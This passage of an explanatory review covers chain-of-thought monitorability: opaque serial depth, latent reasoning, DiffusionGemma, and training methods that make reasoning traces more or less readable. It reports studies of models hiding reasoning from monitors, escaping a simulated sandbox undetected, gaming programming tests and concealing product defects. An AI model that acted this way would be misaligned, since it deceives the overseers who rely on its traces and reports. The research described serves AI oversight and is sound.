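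These figures are upper bounds, because nobody knows how to find the shallowest possible circuit for a network of this size. They also depend on what counts as one operation. When *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single operation, the figure for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954 instead of 4,490. Depths are therefore only comparable if they were calculated the same way, and Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers report the depth of a secret model as a multiple of a public one's.

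Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that estimates depth from a model's code, though it overestimates the Gemma 3 figures by about 28%. They used it on a *mixture-of-experts* model, which activates only some of its parts for each token, and got 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that such designs probably have lower depth, but the comparison is weak because their model had 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48. In later figures for Gemma 4, the mixture-of-experts model has greater depth than the larger 31B model, at 21,235 compared with 13,750.

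### Designs that bypass the text

The argument that long chains of computation must go through the text depends on the transformer's design. In a *recurrent network*, some of the hidden numbers pass directly from one token's position to the next, so a chain can grow with every token without going through the text. In *latent reasoning*, the network feeds its final layer's output back into its first layer instead of choosing a token, and can do this many times before it writes anything. The best-known example is COCONUT, which researchers at Meta proposed in 2024.

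Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how depth grows in each design. Let L be the number of layers, D the number of values the network holds for each token, T the length of the text in tokens, and R the number of reasoning steps. The last column gives the results for a hypothetical example with L = 60, D = 4,096, T = 65,536 and R = 10,000. The formulas leave out constant factors, so only the rough proportions are meaningful.

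| Design | Opaque serial depth grows as | Invented network |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | L × (log T + log D) | 1,680 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | about 787,000 |
| Latent reasoning | L × R × (log T + log D) | 16.8 million |

By this measure, the depth has no limit if a model can store hidden numbers in permanent memory, read them back later, compute with them and store the results again.

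Many real designs fall between these rows. Mamba, a recurrent design, usually passes hidden numbers from token to token, but Sheffield and colleagues point out that a circuit can do the same calculation mostly in parallel, so its depth is only moderately greater than a transformer's. A *looped transformer* runs its layers several times before it produces a token. Running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as 120 ordinary layers, so looping is in itself no worse than a taller stack, but it makes adding depth much easier.

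A large depth can also be harmless. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is unusually deep by Sheffield and colleagues' count because each of its 61 layers twice runs a routine that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers. These routines add 12,200 steps, but they have no learned parameters and couldn't do any reasoning, so Sheffield and colleagues treat the high count as a flaw in their measure.

### Filler tokens

Depth doesn't measure how much a network can compute in parallel, which increases with the length of the text even if the text is meaningless. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers on puzzles such as deciding whether any three items in a list sum to zero. The models failed when they had to answer immediately, but solved this puzzle perfectly when a row of dots came before the answer. The network can check different combinations at different dots and collect the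 results at the end. The longest chain of computation still goes through each layer only once, so the dots hardly change the opaque serial depth.

The models learned to use the dots only if their training also included suitable examples of written reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues had found that large models of the time gained nothing from filler tokens on ordinary questions. But according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), recent frontier models do better at mathematics without a reasoning trace if they get filler tokens. A row of dots is an extreme case of text that helps the model without showing the reader how.

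### Which points count as readable?

To calculate opaque serial depth, one must first decide which points people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no precise definition exists, but they suggest two ways to decide.

One way to test whether a point in the computation is readable is to ask readers questions about it. Researchers start with a fact they know about the computation, such as whether the prompt contained a hint, and check whether a reader can work it out from that point. In a stricter version, they look for questions that readers can't answer. For example, researchers have given models tasks that the models can do only with a trace, then tried to get them to hide what they were doing from a monitor. The models struggled, which suggests that their traces were readable. But a reader may also fail because the information was never at that point, so a wrong answer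 doesn't prove that the point is unreadable. Researchers also can't run this kind of test until the model exists.

The second way is to look at how training shaped the tokens at that point. If training pushed them to imitate human writing or look good to people, they probably mean roughly what they mean to people. Other training pressures, such as rewards for solving hard problems, weaken this argument. Researchers can check by paraphrasing a trace. If the model relies on the ordinary meaning of the words, the paraphrase should work as well as the original. Sheffield and colleagues cite such a test on Claude Mythos Preview, in which training a base model on paraphrased traces worked about as well as training it on the originals.

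Sheffield and colleagues turn the second approach into a rule that anyone can apply before training begins. They call a point *natural-language-rooted* if it meets three conditions:

- The model started from pretraining in which it learned to produce material that people understand at that point. Code and images count as well as prose.
- The point can only output tokens whose meanings come from that pretraining. New symbols or continuous numbers rule it out.
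- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data, for example as a code for its internal activations.

They also exclude any point through which training sends error signals back from later computation, because those signals could turn its contents into a private code.

The rule is deliberately lenient in every other respect. It still counts a trace as readable if later training garbles it, so a model can have low depth under the rule even when nobody can follow its reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring traces to stay legible, but they worry that developers would then train models to write traces that look like clean English, which could make the traces less faithful. They also wanted a measure that companies could use when deciding what to build. That seems reasonable for planning, but it means that low depth under this rule is not evidence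 that a particular trace is readable.

The two papers disagree about some designs, such as a network that takes in a blend of several likely tokens at each step instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call the blend readable, because it consists of ordinary tokens and the training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model never saw such blends in pretraining. Over 1,000 reasoning steps, the opaque serial depth differs by a factor of 1,000 depending on which view is used.

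### DiffusionGemma: 28.6 times or 1.1 times?

DiffusionGemma, a Google model from 2026, illustrates the disagreement. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing one token after another. Between revisions it passes along the current tokens, which anyone can read, and a list of numbers for each position that blends all the candidate tokens there.

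Engels and colleagues compared its depth with that of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model from which Google adapted it. If the blends are unreadable, a chain can run through all 48 revisions, giving a depth of 608,016, 28.6 times the ordinary model's. If they are readable, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's. The larger figure is a worst case because the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would still make it roughly seven to ten times as deep as the ordinary model.

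The researchers tested which figure was closer to the truth by removing most of the information from the blends. They kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science, so it didn't need the removed information for these tests.

Engels and colleagues then examined the remaining tokens on 800 real user prompts. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% were recognisable as guesses at the final text, even in the first revisions, because they matched or resembled the token that ended up at that position or a nearby one. When they kept the eight most likely tokens instead, many more were unrecognisable, especially in late revisions, when the model is nearly certain of one token and the other seven are probably noise. They say they can't rule out that this apparent noise carries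 hidden reasoning.

These results support the lower figure for this model, at least in the restricted version tested. To read everything, a person would still have to go through about 98,000 guesses (eight tokens at each of 256 positions, over 48 revisions) for a passage of perhaps 200 words.

Reading the guesses also doesn't explain how the model got from one set to the next. In one example, DiffusionGemma had to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before giving its reasoning. It first put down 9, then filled in the reasoning, and then changed the answer to 8, which is correct. A reader of the finished text would assume that the 8 came before the reasoning.

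In another example, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It often wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next numbers, and only then replaced it, so the final text doesn't contain the digit the calculation depended on. Engels and colleagues treat this as a problem of *algorithmic transparency*, which they define as the ability to reconstruct the process from its intermediate states. This definition is close to the later reading of the term and doesn't cover how the model learned.

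On a standard set of tests, DiffusionGemma's output was about as informative to monitors as Gemma 4's. This may be partly because DiffusionGemma writes long answers in many blocks, one after another.

Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, DiffusionGemma has high depth whatever these experiments found, because pretraining never gave the blends a clear meaning for people. Sheffield and colleagues welcome this kind of research but doubt that it will work as well on larger models. Engels and colleagues also warn that heavy training on task success could make a future model's blends much more opaque. The experiments are better evidence about DiffusionGemma itself, while the rule is more useful for judging a model that nobody has trained yet.

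### Harder problems without written working

If a model can solve a problem without a trace, a trace for that problem may leave out most of the computation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability when it tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that made oversight possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

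Researchers had models answer mathematics problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The estimated limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their traces. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Because the instructions were explicit, the test doesn't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

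Another test had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try, and it comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor saw only the model's actions, not its trace, so the result is evidence about how much people could miss without traces. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

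### The depth of GPT-6 Astra

Astra's results raise the question of whether its design allows longer hidden chains. In September 2026, Fortune (2026), following The Information, reported that Astra used a method called recurrent depth and that part of its chain of thought was therefore no longer in natural language. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, disputes the claim about natural language and suggests that The Information may have misunderstood looped transformers or meant some other technique. Looping reuses layers, which adds hidden computation before each token, as extra layers would, but doesn't by itself remove the written trace. Raschka thinks that, at most, a model that loops more may need fewer written tokens, as larger models do.

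Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the computational depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes this statement and takes it as ruling out the worst fears. The statement does rule out anything like 10,000 steps of latent reasoning, but outsiders can't use it to calculate the models' depth because GPT-4's depth isn't public.

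A factor of two is also larger than it sounds. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. Under a standard rule for efficient training, that number grows with the square root of the computing power used, so

depth ∝ (computing power)^(1/8).

If computing power grows fivefold each year, depth grows by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year and doubles every three to four years. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. They consider greater depth a plausible cause of the drop in monitorability that OpenAI reported for Astra, but say the cause is unclear.

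Depth probably doesn't fully explain the jump from 6 to 40 minutes. A student's minutes don't convert into serial steps, and opaque serial depth limits how long a hidden chain of reasoning can be but doesn't measure how well the network uses it. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's own models and found that they reason better without a trace if pretraining has made them better at predicting text. Some design changes also helped. Transformers could therefore do more and more of their reasoning without a trace even if their depth never changed.

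A switch to latent reasoning would increase hidden computation much more. The experts AISI interviewed for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant. Engels and colleagues explain that choosing a single token discards most of what the network has just computed, which gives developers a reason to pass on the hidden numbers instead. But they add that models learn to reason in human language during pretraining, and that finding something better would probably take a great deal of further training.

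## Is the training that produces readable traces understood?

Under mild conditions, the lender can prove that only one set of weights gives the loan rule its lowest error. The error curves upward in every direction, so if two different sets tied for the lowest error, their average would have an even lower error, which is impossible. Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean this kind of knowledge about a learning algorithm.

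The proof fails for a neural network. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the network's weights but not its outputs. Averaging the two sets of weights usually gives a network with different, worse outputs. Training can also arrive at networks that behave differently from each other, and no theorem lets us predict which one it will reach, or whether that network's traces will be readable or faithful.

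Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) write in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that the changes in a model's parameters during reinforcement learning "remain poorly understood", but they found a surprisingly simple pattern in them. When they broke the changes down into components, the largest one alone recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. But this result concerns how well the model performs, and a model could improve in this way whether or not anyone could read its traces.

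### What the training rewards

In pretraining, a reasoning model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), developers commonly fine-tune it next on long sample traces, then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this last stage, the model attempts problems that a program can grade, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely.

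If the program marks only the final answer, training tries to maximise

average reward = Σ p(trace | input) × p(answer | input, trace) × reward(answer),

summed over every possible trace and answer. The reward depends on the answer alone. Two networks that are right equally often get the same score, even if one writes out Pythagoras' theorem and the other writes gibberish. So even a proof that training always reaches the highest possible score would leave the content of the traces open.

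A similar proof for pretraining wouldn't help much either. A network that predicted human text perfectly would write about its reasoning as people write about theirs. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it described using the method taught in school, as people do, but the network had computed the sum differently. Imitating people can give a model's words their usual meanings without making its account of itself true.

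### Why traces start out in ordinary language

The main reason to expect readable traces is the order of training. Before reinforcement learning begins, the model has learned from text that people wrote for one another what usually follows "the square root of 169 is". Reinforcement learning can only strengthen traces that the model writes, and at first nearly all of these are in ordinary language. The model has also had the most practice with ordinary language. For this reason, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* calls ordinary language a good local optimum, meaning that small departures from it would probably make the model worse.

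An invented example shows how strong this argument is. Suppose a model writes 99% of its traces in English and 1% in a private shorthand. The English traces lead to the right answer 70% of the time and the shorthand 90%. If each round of training scales the share of each style by its success rate, the shorthand's share after one round is

0.01 × 0.9 ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.7) = 1.28%.

After 19 rounds, more than half of the traces use the shorthand. But if the shorthand starts at one trace in a billion, a model that writes a few million traces in training will probably never produce it, so training can't reward it. And if both styles succeed equally often, training favors neither. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies such "rich-get-richer" effects, in which the model's state before reinforcement learning shapes what the training amplifies.

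The weakness of the argument is that a model could develop a private code gradually. It could drop a few words, then a few more, or use "wait" a little differently each time. As long as the answers stay right, a reward for answers wouldn't reverse any of these changes, and a bonus for short traces would encourage some of them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) describes reasoning in human language as a unique opportunity for safety, but warns that it may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

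### Have traces drifted?

Training on answers alone can change what traces mean, but doesn't always. In maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues, one model produced valid traces far less often after this training, while another model's traces stayed valid.

Large models learn from far more ordinary text, and their traces have remained mostly readable. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a review of how developers train downloadable models, notes that GPT-5's traces contain some illegible gibberish and that models often leave out important steps. It still concludes that models mostly reason in a way people can understand where it matters, and calls this a "happy accident". The paraphrasing test on Claude Mythos Preview is also evidence against a private code.

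*Monitorability as a Free Gift* describes how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can improve traces without anyone intending it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found the opposite effect when the reward doesn't match what the developers wanted. The two findings are compatible, since a model that earns its reward by solving the problem has less to leave out of its trace than one that earns it by exploiting a loophole. But developers can't tell which effect to expect unless they know whether the reward contains a loophole.

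GPT-6 Astra is the clearest recent case of a leading model becoming harder to monitor through its traces. The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's own report on the model, which says that its traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. This seems to be more because Astra writes less than because its words have changed meaning. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, Astra often answers fairly easy problems without a trace and writes shorter traces on hard ones. In an independent test cited in the article, Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without a trace were 8.6 times those of the next best model.

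### Decisions that change traces as a side effect

Wang and colleagues' study, which linked reasoning without a trace to better pretraining, tracks how OpenAI's models changed from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the researchers attribute the loss of transparency to the models' design, the training methods and the wish to save computing power, as well as greater ability. OpenAI had found earlier that a smaller model with a long trace can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, so a company that answers millions of requests has a financial reason to prefer the short trace. *Monitoring Monitorability* also found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor.

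Developers can make such trade-offs without deciding what a trace should look like. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) isolated one of them in *Monitorability Is Trainable* by rewarding gpt-oss-120b for short traces when its answers were correct. Another language model rated the traces from 0 to 4 for coverage and legibility, and the researchers combined the two ratings into one score. After 200 training steps, the average score on graduate-level science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. The traces were still good by this measure, but 200 steps is a short run.

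Training a model against a monitor that reads its traces can make the traces look benign without changing the behaviour. OpenAI has therefore committed to not directly optimising the traces of its frontier models, but it has accidentally broken this commitment. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines an incident in which graders had seen the traces during training. OpenAI investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected how well people could monitor the models. The evidence removed about 80% of the reviewer's concern about the incident. A guarantee of the kind Lipton describes would have let the developers work out the effect from the training procedure instead of looking for damage afterwards.

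Hiding the traces from the graders doesn't fully solve the problem. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* explains that a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking traces too, because the same network produces both. Safe-looking traces may also make safe answers more likely, so rewarding the answers would reinforce those traces.

### How well models control their traces

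Some effects of training are unexpected. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presents CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that measure how well models can follow instructions about their own traces. Each task combines a problem from an existing test with an instruction such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the proportion of traces that comply.

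The researchers tested 13 reasoning models, and the frontier models among them scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their traces raised the scores slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced it. In one model with 7 billion parameters, the score fell by more than a factor of ten during that training.

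OpenAI welcomed the low scores, because a model that can't keep its trace in lowercase probably can't disguise a plan in it either. It also wrote that it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that scores later rose, with results for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The fall in scores during the small model's training did not predict this rise.

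A model's ability to control its trace is only indirect evidence about what it will hide. Following an instruction about lowercase letters may take a different skill from leaving out a motive. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the instruction used and how monitorability was measured. Inc. Russia reports that, in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control were no better at evading a monitor.

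### Rewarding traces for being informative

Developers could also train directly for the property they want. Anwar and colleagues try this with *mutual information*, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Here it measures how much the trace reveals about the output beyond what the question already reveals:

I(output; trace | input) = average of log [ p(output | input, trace) ÷ p(output | input) ].

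The denominator is the sum over all possible traces from the first section, which nobody can compute. The researchers estimate it by having the model write n traces with outputs for the same question. They then calculate how probable each output would have been after each of the n traces. Each trace earns

reward = (1 ÷ output length) × [ log p(output | input, own trace) − log (average of p(output | input, trace) over all n traces) ].

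In the triangle question with n = 2, one trace might lead to the answer 30 and the other to 33, with each answer counted as one token. If each answer has probability 0.95 after its own trace and 0.05 after the other, its average probability across the two traces is 0.5, so each trace's reward is log(0.95 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.64. If each answer has probability 0.5 after either trace, the reward is zero, because the trace doesn't affect the answer's probability.

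The reward doesn't measure correctness, since the wrong trace receives as much as the right one. It doesn't quite measure faithfulness either. Two excellent traces that both lead to 30 with probability 0.95 would receive nothing, because neither distinguishes its answer from the other's. A model could also get the reward by stating its answer at the end of a trace that explains nothing.

A private code would also score well, as long as the network could decode it. An earlier paper from some of the same researchers, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, shows that mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, partly because a monitor may be unable to extract the information. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a penalty for changes in p(output | input, trace), which describes how the network turns a given trace into an output.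 If "safe" in a trace used to lead to safe code, the model is penalized if it starts leading to anything else. The model can still change which traces it writes. The training also ignores differences among the most informative quarter of traces, so that it concentrates on improving the rest.

The penalty's effect is clearest in an experiment on a small model that the researchers had first trained to game programming tests without mentioning it in its traces. A program counted as "gamed" if it passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones.

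| Training | Gamed | Correct | Gaming that the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Mutual information only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Mutual information and penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Gaming almost disappeared without the penalty, but about two thirds of the programs were neither gamed nor correct. With the penalty, nearly half were correct and false alarms stayed rare, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining gaming.

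The code became correct more often even though neither version rewarded correctness. Anwar and colleagues swapped traces between the old and new models and found that the old model could already turn the new traces into correct programs. Training had mainly changed which traces the model produces for a given input, or p(trace | input). They call this *replacement*, because the model reasons differently and behaves differently as a result. The alternative is *revelation*, in which the model behaves as before but its trace now shows what it is doing.

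A second experiment started with gpt-oss-120b, which had learned to conceal product defects from customers. The researchers had fine-tuned it on invented documents that described a monitor and a threat of shutdown. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, yet the model's traces revealed less of its strategy, so text alone can change how a model writes its traces. After the new training, the model denied defects in 24.5% of the relevant conversations, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials, up from 39.5%.

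The gains were smaller for the model that had learned to write short traces. On the science questions, it recovered 56% of its lost score and kept 80% of the reduction in length. But the loss was only 0.31 points on a four-point scale, so the model regained less than 0.2 points. On competition mathematics, it recovered 24%.

Anwar and colleagues also checked whether the new training gave the traces more influence on the answer. They looked for passages that changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Before the training, 37.4% of the short traces contained at least one such passage, and afterwards up to 41.9% did. The margins of error overlap widely, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. Most traces contained no such passage before or after the training. All these experiments used fairly small models or ones that the researchers had modified,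 and they don't show whether the method would work on problems that arise naturally in stronger models.

### Towards a theory of reinforcement learning

A theory could tell developers in advance which traits a given reward will spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. A trait here can be anything that researchers can score, such as how often a trace uses the private shorthand. In its general form, the equation is

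change in average trait = Cov(reward, trait) ÷ average reward + transmission.

The covariance is positive if responses with the trait tend to get higher rewards. In the shorthand example, it is 0.01 × 0.99 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.00198. Dividing it by the average reward, 0.702, gives a change of 0.0028, which matches the rise from 1% to 1.28%. The transmission term covers changes in how strongly the same response shows the trait. It is zero here because a trace in shorthand stays in shorthand.

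A trait can therefore spread without helping to earn the reward, if it happens to occur in successful responses. The researchers tested the equation on features inside a network while it learned to solve school mathematics problems. They measured the features at layer 12 and trained only the layers above it, so that the same text would always produce the same scores and the transmission term would be zero. Over 20 training steps, the equation closely tracked the changes in features that initially had a positive, a negative or no correlation with reward. This is good evidence that the equation correctly accounts for such changes, but a developer can't use it to predict the covariance a thousand steps later, when the model is writing different responses.

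*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers want it to replace the qualitative arguments that dominate the subject, and they tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. It predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as working out what the grader rewards. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives a similar result. In that model, the rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over, and the boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

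Real models don't yet follow a simple rule. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of o3 from later in training acted more in line with the preferences they attributed to their grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. A single replication on a different model doesn't refute the original result, but it shows how far the theory is from the guarantee for logistic regression. None of this work yet guarantees that traces will stay readable, although the same equations could cover readability as a trait.

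### Does the trace show the procedure?

The later reading of algorithmic transparency covers only how a model gets from input to output, not how it was trained. If that process only has to be open to inspection, the criterion is oddly easy to meet, because anyone who downloads gpt-oss can inspect every multiplication. But if the user has to understand the process, inspecting billions of multiplications isn't enough, and a trace seems to offer a shorter way to understand it.

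The working for the loan applicant shows both the results and the procedure. It lists a contribution of −10 and shows that this comes from one late payment, at −10 points per late payment. A line such as "25 + 144 = 169" in a language model's trace also gives an operation that a reader can repeat, but it doesn't show how the network produced the 169.

Traces show even less about how a model selects its next step. In the problem about binary digits, the trace records the decision to convert the number to decimal, but not how the network selected that step over the alternatives. That selection happened in the forward passes that produced the sentence.

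Sometimes the intermediate results are missing too. Researchers had earlier trained models to work without visible steps by gradually removing the steps from the training examples, and the models reached over 50% accuracy on school word problems. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found invisible reasoning in standard pretrained models without such training. In OpenAI's tests of Astra, according to Financial Express, some successful simulated attacks had no trace and consisted only of commands to software tools.

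A log of the maze-solving algorithm A* would meet this version of the criterion, even though it too is only a list of intermediate results. The algorithm's rule is public and fixed, so a reader can check that each line follows from the ones before. No published rule connects the lines of a language model's trace, so the triangle trace could come from a network that calculates the 13 or from one that has memorized it.

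## Can a system be built so that its trace meets the criteria?

A language model can write a program as its trace, and ordinary software can run that program to get the answer. A reader can then check how each line leads to the next without knowing anything about the network, because the programming language has published rules that connect the lines. This goes further than the approach of Anwar and colleagues and of Hase and Potts, who rewarded models for informative or predictive traces. A reward changes what the model tends to write, but the network still produces the answer.

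In the probability formula from the first section, the answer depends on p(answer | input, trace), so the network can always go back to the question. A two-stage design takes the question out of the second factor:

p(trace, answer | input) = p(trace | input) × p(answer | trace).

An opaque model still writes the trace, but the question can now affect the answer only through the written text.

### Writing a program and running it

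In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lyu and colleagues had a language model rewrite each question in code or another formal language, and a separate program then ran the result. Other researchers had proposed a similar method, program-aided language models, in 2022.

One GSM8K problem describes a raspberry bush with 6 clusters of 20 fruit each and 67 single fruit, and asks for the total. A model could translate it like this:

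```
clusters = 6
fruit_per_cluster = 20
single_fruit = 67
in_clusters = clusters * fruit_per_cluster
total = in_clusters + single_fruit
```

The interpreter, the software that runs the program, calculates 6 × 20 = 120 and 120 + 67 = 187. Anyone who follows the same two lines must also get 187, so the execution is simulatable. It is also decomposable, because each line shows which values it uses. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, readers could rarely tell which earlier step a later one depended on, but here the last line uses "in_clusters" and fails without it. The execution is algorithmically transparent because the interpreter was not trained and its behaviour follows from the published definition of the programming language.

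The variable names matter only to the reader. The interpreter would still return 187 if the model had named the clusters "bees", so even the second stage is easy to understand only if the first stage produces sensible names.

The first stage, the translation, meets none of the criteria. Suppose the model puts the brackets in the wrong place and multiplies 6 by the sum of 20 and 67. The interpreter returns 522, and the program shows exactly how the system got 522 from those numbers, but not why the network grouped them that way. *Logic-LM* (2023), which translates logic puzzles for a symbolic solver, describes its reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition seems misplaced, because the solver's steps produce the answer whether or not the translation is right. A correct translation only ensures that the solver answers the question the user asked.

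A biased translation is harder to notice than a wrong one. Suppose the lender has a language model read each applicant's file and write the loan rule's sum as a program. Some files contain a late payment that the applicant disputes. If the model counts disputed late payments only for applicants from certain postcodes, every program will still be short, with correct arithmetic and no mention of a postcode. Someone would have to compare many applicants' programs to find the pattern.

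The split doesn't have to reduce accuracy on problems that suit code. Lyu and colleagues sampled several programs per question, took the most common answer, and got the best results at the time on 7 of 10 datasets among methods that learn from a few examples in the prompt. Part of this advantage probably came from the interpreter, which doesn't make the arithmetic mistakes that language models made in 2023.

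### Checking the types of each step

A program can run even if its steps make no sense, such as adding dollars to raspberries. Perrier (2025) tries to catch such steps automatically in *Typed Chain-of-Thought*. The method draws on the Curry–Howard correspondence, a result in logic that matches each proof with a program and each proposition with a type. A type is roughly a description of the kind of value a program produces. On this view, a trace whose steps all have matching types resembles a checked proof.

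Perrier had GPT-5 write its steps in a fixed format and gave each value a type and a unit. In the raspberry problem, 6, 20 and 67 are all counts, so the software accepts 6 × 20 = 120 and 120 + 67 = 187 as counts too. It links the accepted steps in a graph and looks for a path from the given numbers to the answer. The stricter of two versions accepts a trace only if such a path exists, at least 80% of the steps have valid inputs, at least 80% of the arithmetic has consistent units, and the trace passes a consistency check.

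On 199 GSM8K questions, 91.6% of the accepted traces had the right answer, compared with 42.4% of the rejected ones. Acceptance is therefore good evidence that an answer is correct, although 43 accepted traces were wrong. The raspberry program that gives 522 shows one way a wrong trace can be accepted. It adds 20 to 67 and multiplies by 6, using only counts, so it would satisfy the requirements on inputs, units and path.

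The strict version accepted at least one trace for only 56.3% of the questions and gave no answer to the rest. It answered 54.3% of all the questions correctly. Perrier presents this as a gain of about 35 percentage points, but the baseline is GPT-5 answering without any reasoning, which scored 19.6%. Models of that generation solve nearly all GSM8K problems with an ordinary trace, so the strict version gets far fewer questions right than normal use does. Perrier also acknowledges that the checks don't show that the steps drove the network's own computation.

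### Answering without seeing the question

Many questions can't be turned into a few lines of arithmetic. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, kept the two stages but used a language model for both. The model reads the question and writes a short trace in ordinary language. The researchers then remove the question, and the same model has to answer from the trace alone. ("Markovian" refers to processes in which the next state depends only on the current one.)

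They trained the model by reinforcement learning with

reward = log p(correct answer | trace) − log p₀(correct answer | baseline trace),

where p₀ is the probability under the original, untrained model, which also writes the baseline trace. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.8 after the new trace and 0.2 after the baseline one, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. A penalty discourages the model from writing traces that the original model would have found improbable.

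On sums of fifteen numbers below 100, the untrained model listed the numbers and then guessed. One of its totals was 2,314, although fifteen such numbers can't add up to more than 1,485. After training, it added one number at a time, writing lines such as 6 + 89 = 95 and 95 + 38 = 133.

To measure how much the restriction reduces accuracy, Viteri and colleagues trained a second version that could still see the question when answering. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B.

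| Test | Before training | Question visible | Trace only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| **Average** | 19.2% | 70.2% | 66.6% |

The restriction lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, but the drop varied widely between tests. On MMLU it was 13 points, perhaps because a trace of at most 150 tokens can't always hold what matters about a question and its four options.

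The second stage is much less transparent than an interpreter because it is still a language model, and nobody can simulate or decompose how it gets from the trace to the answer. But its only input is the trace, so readers have the same text as the network and can rule out that it used a hint in the question that the trace doesn't contain.

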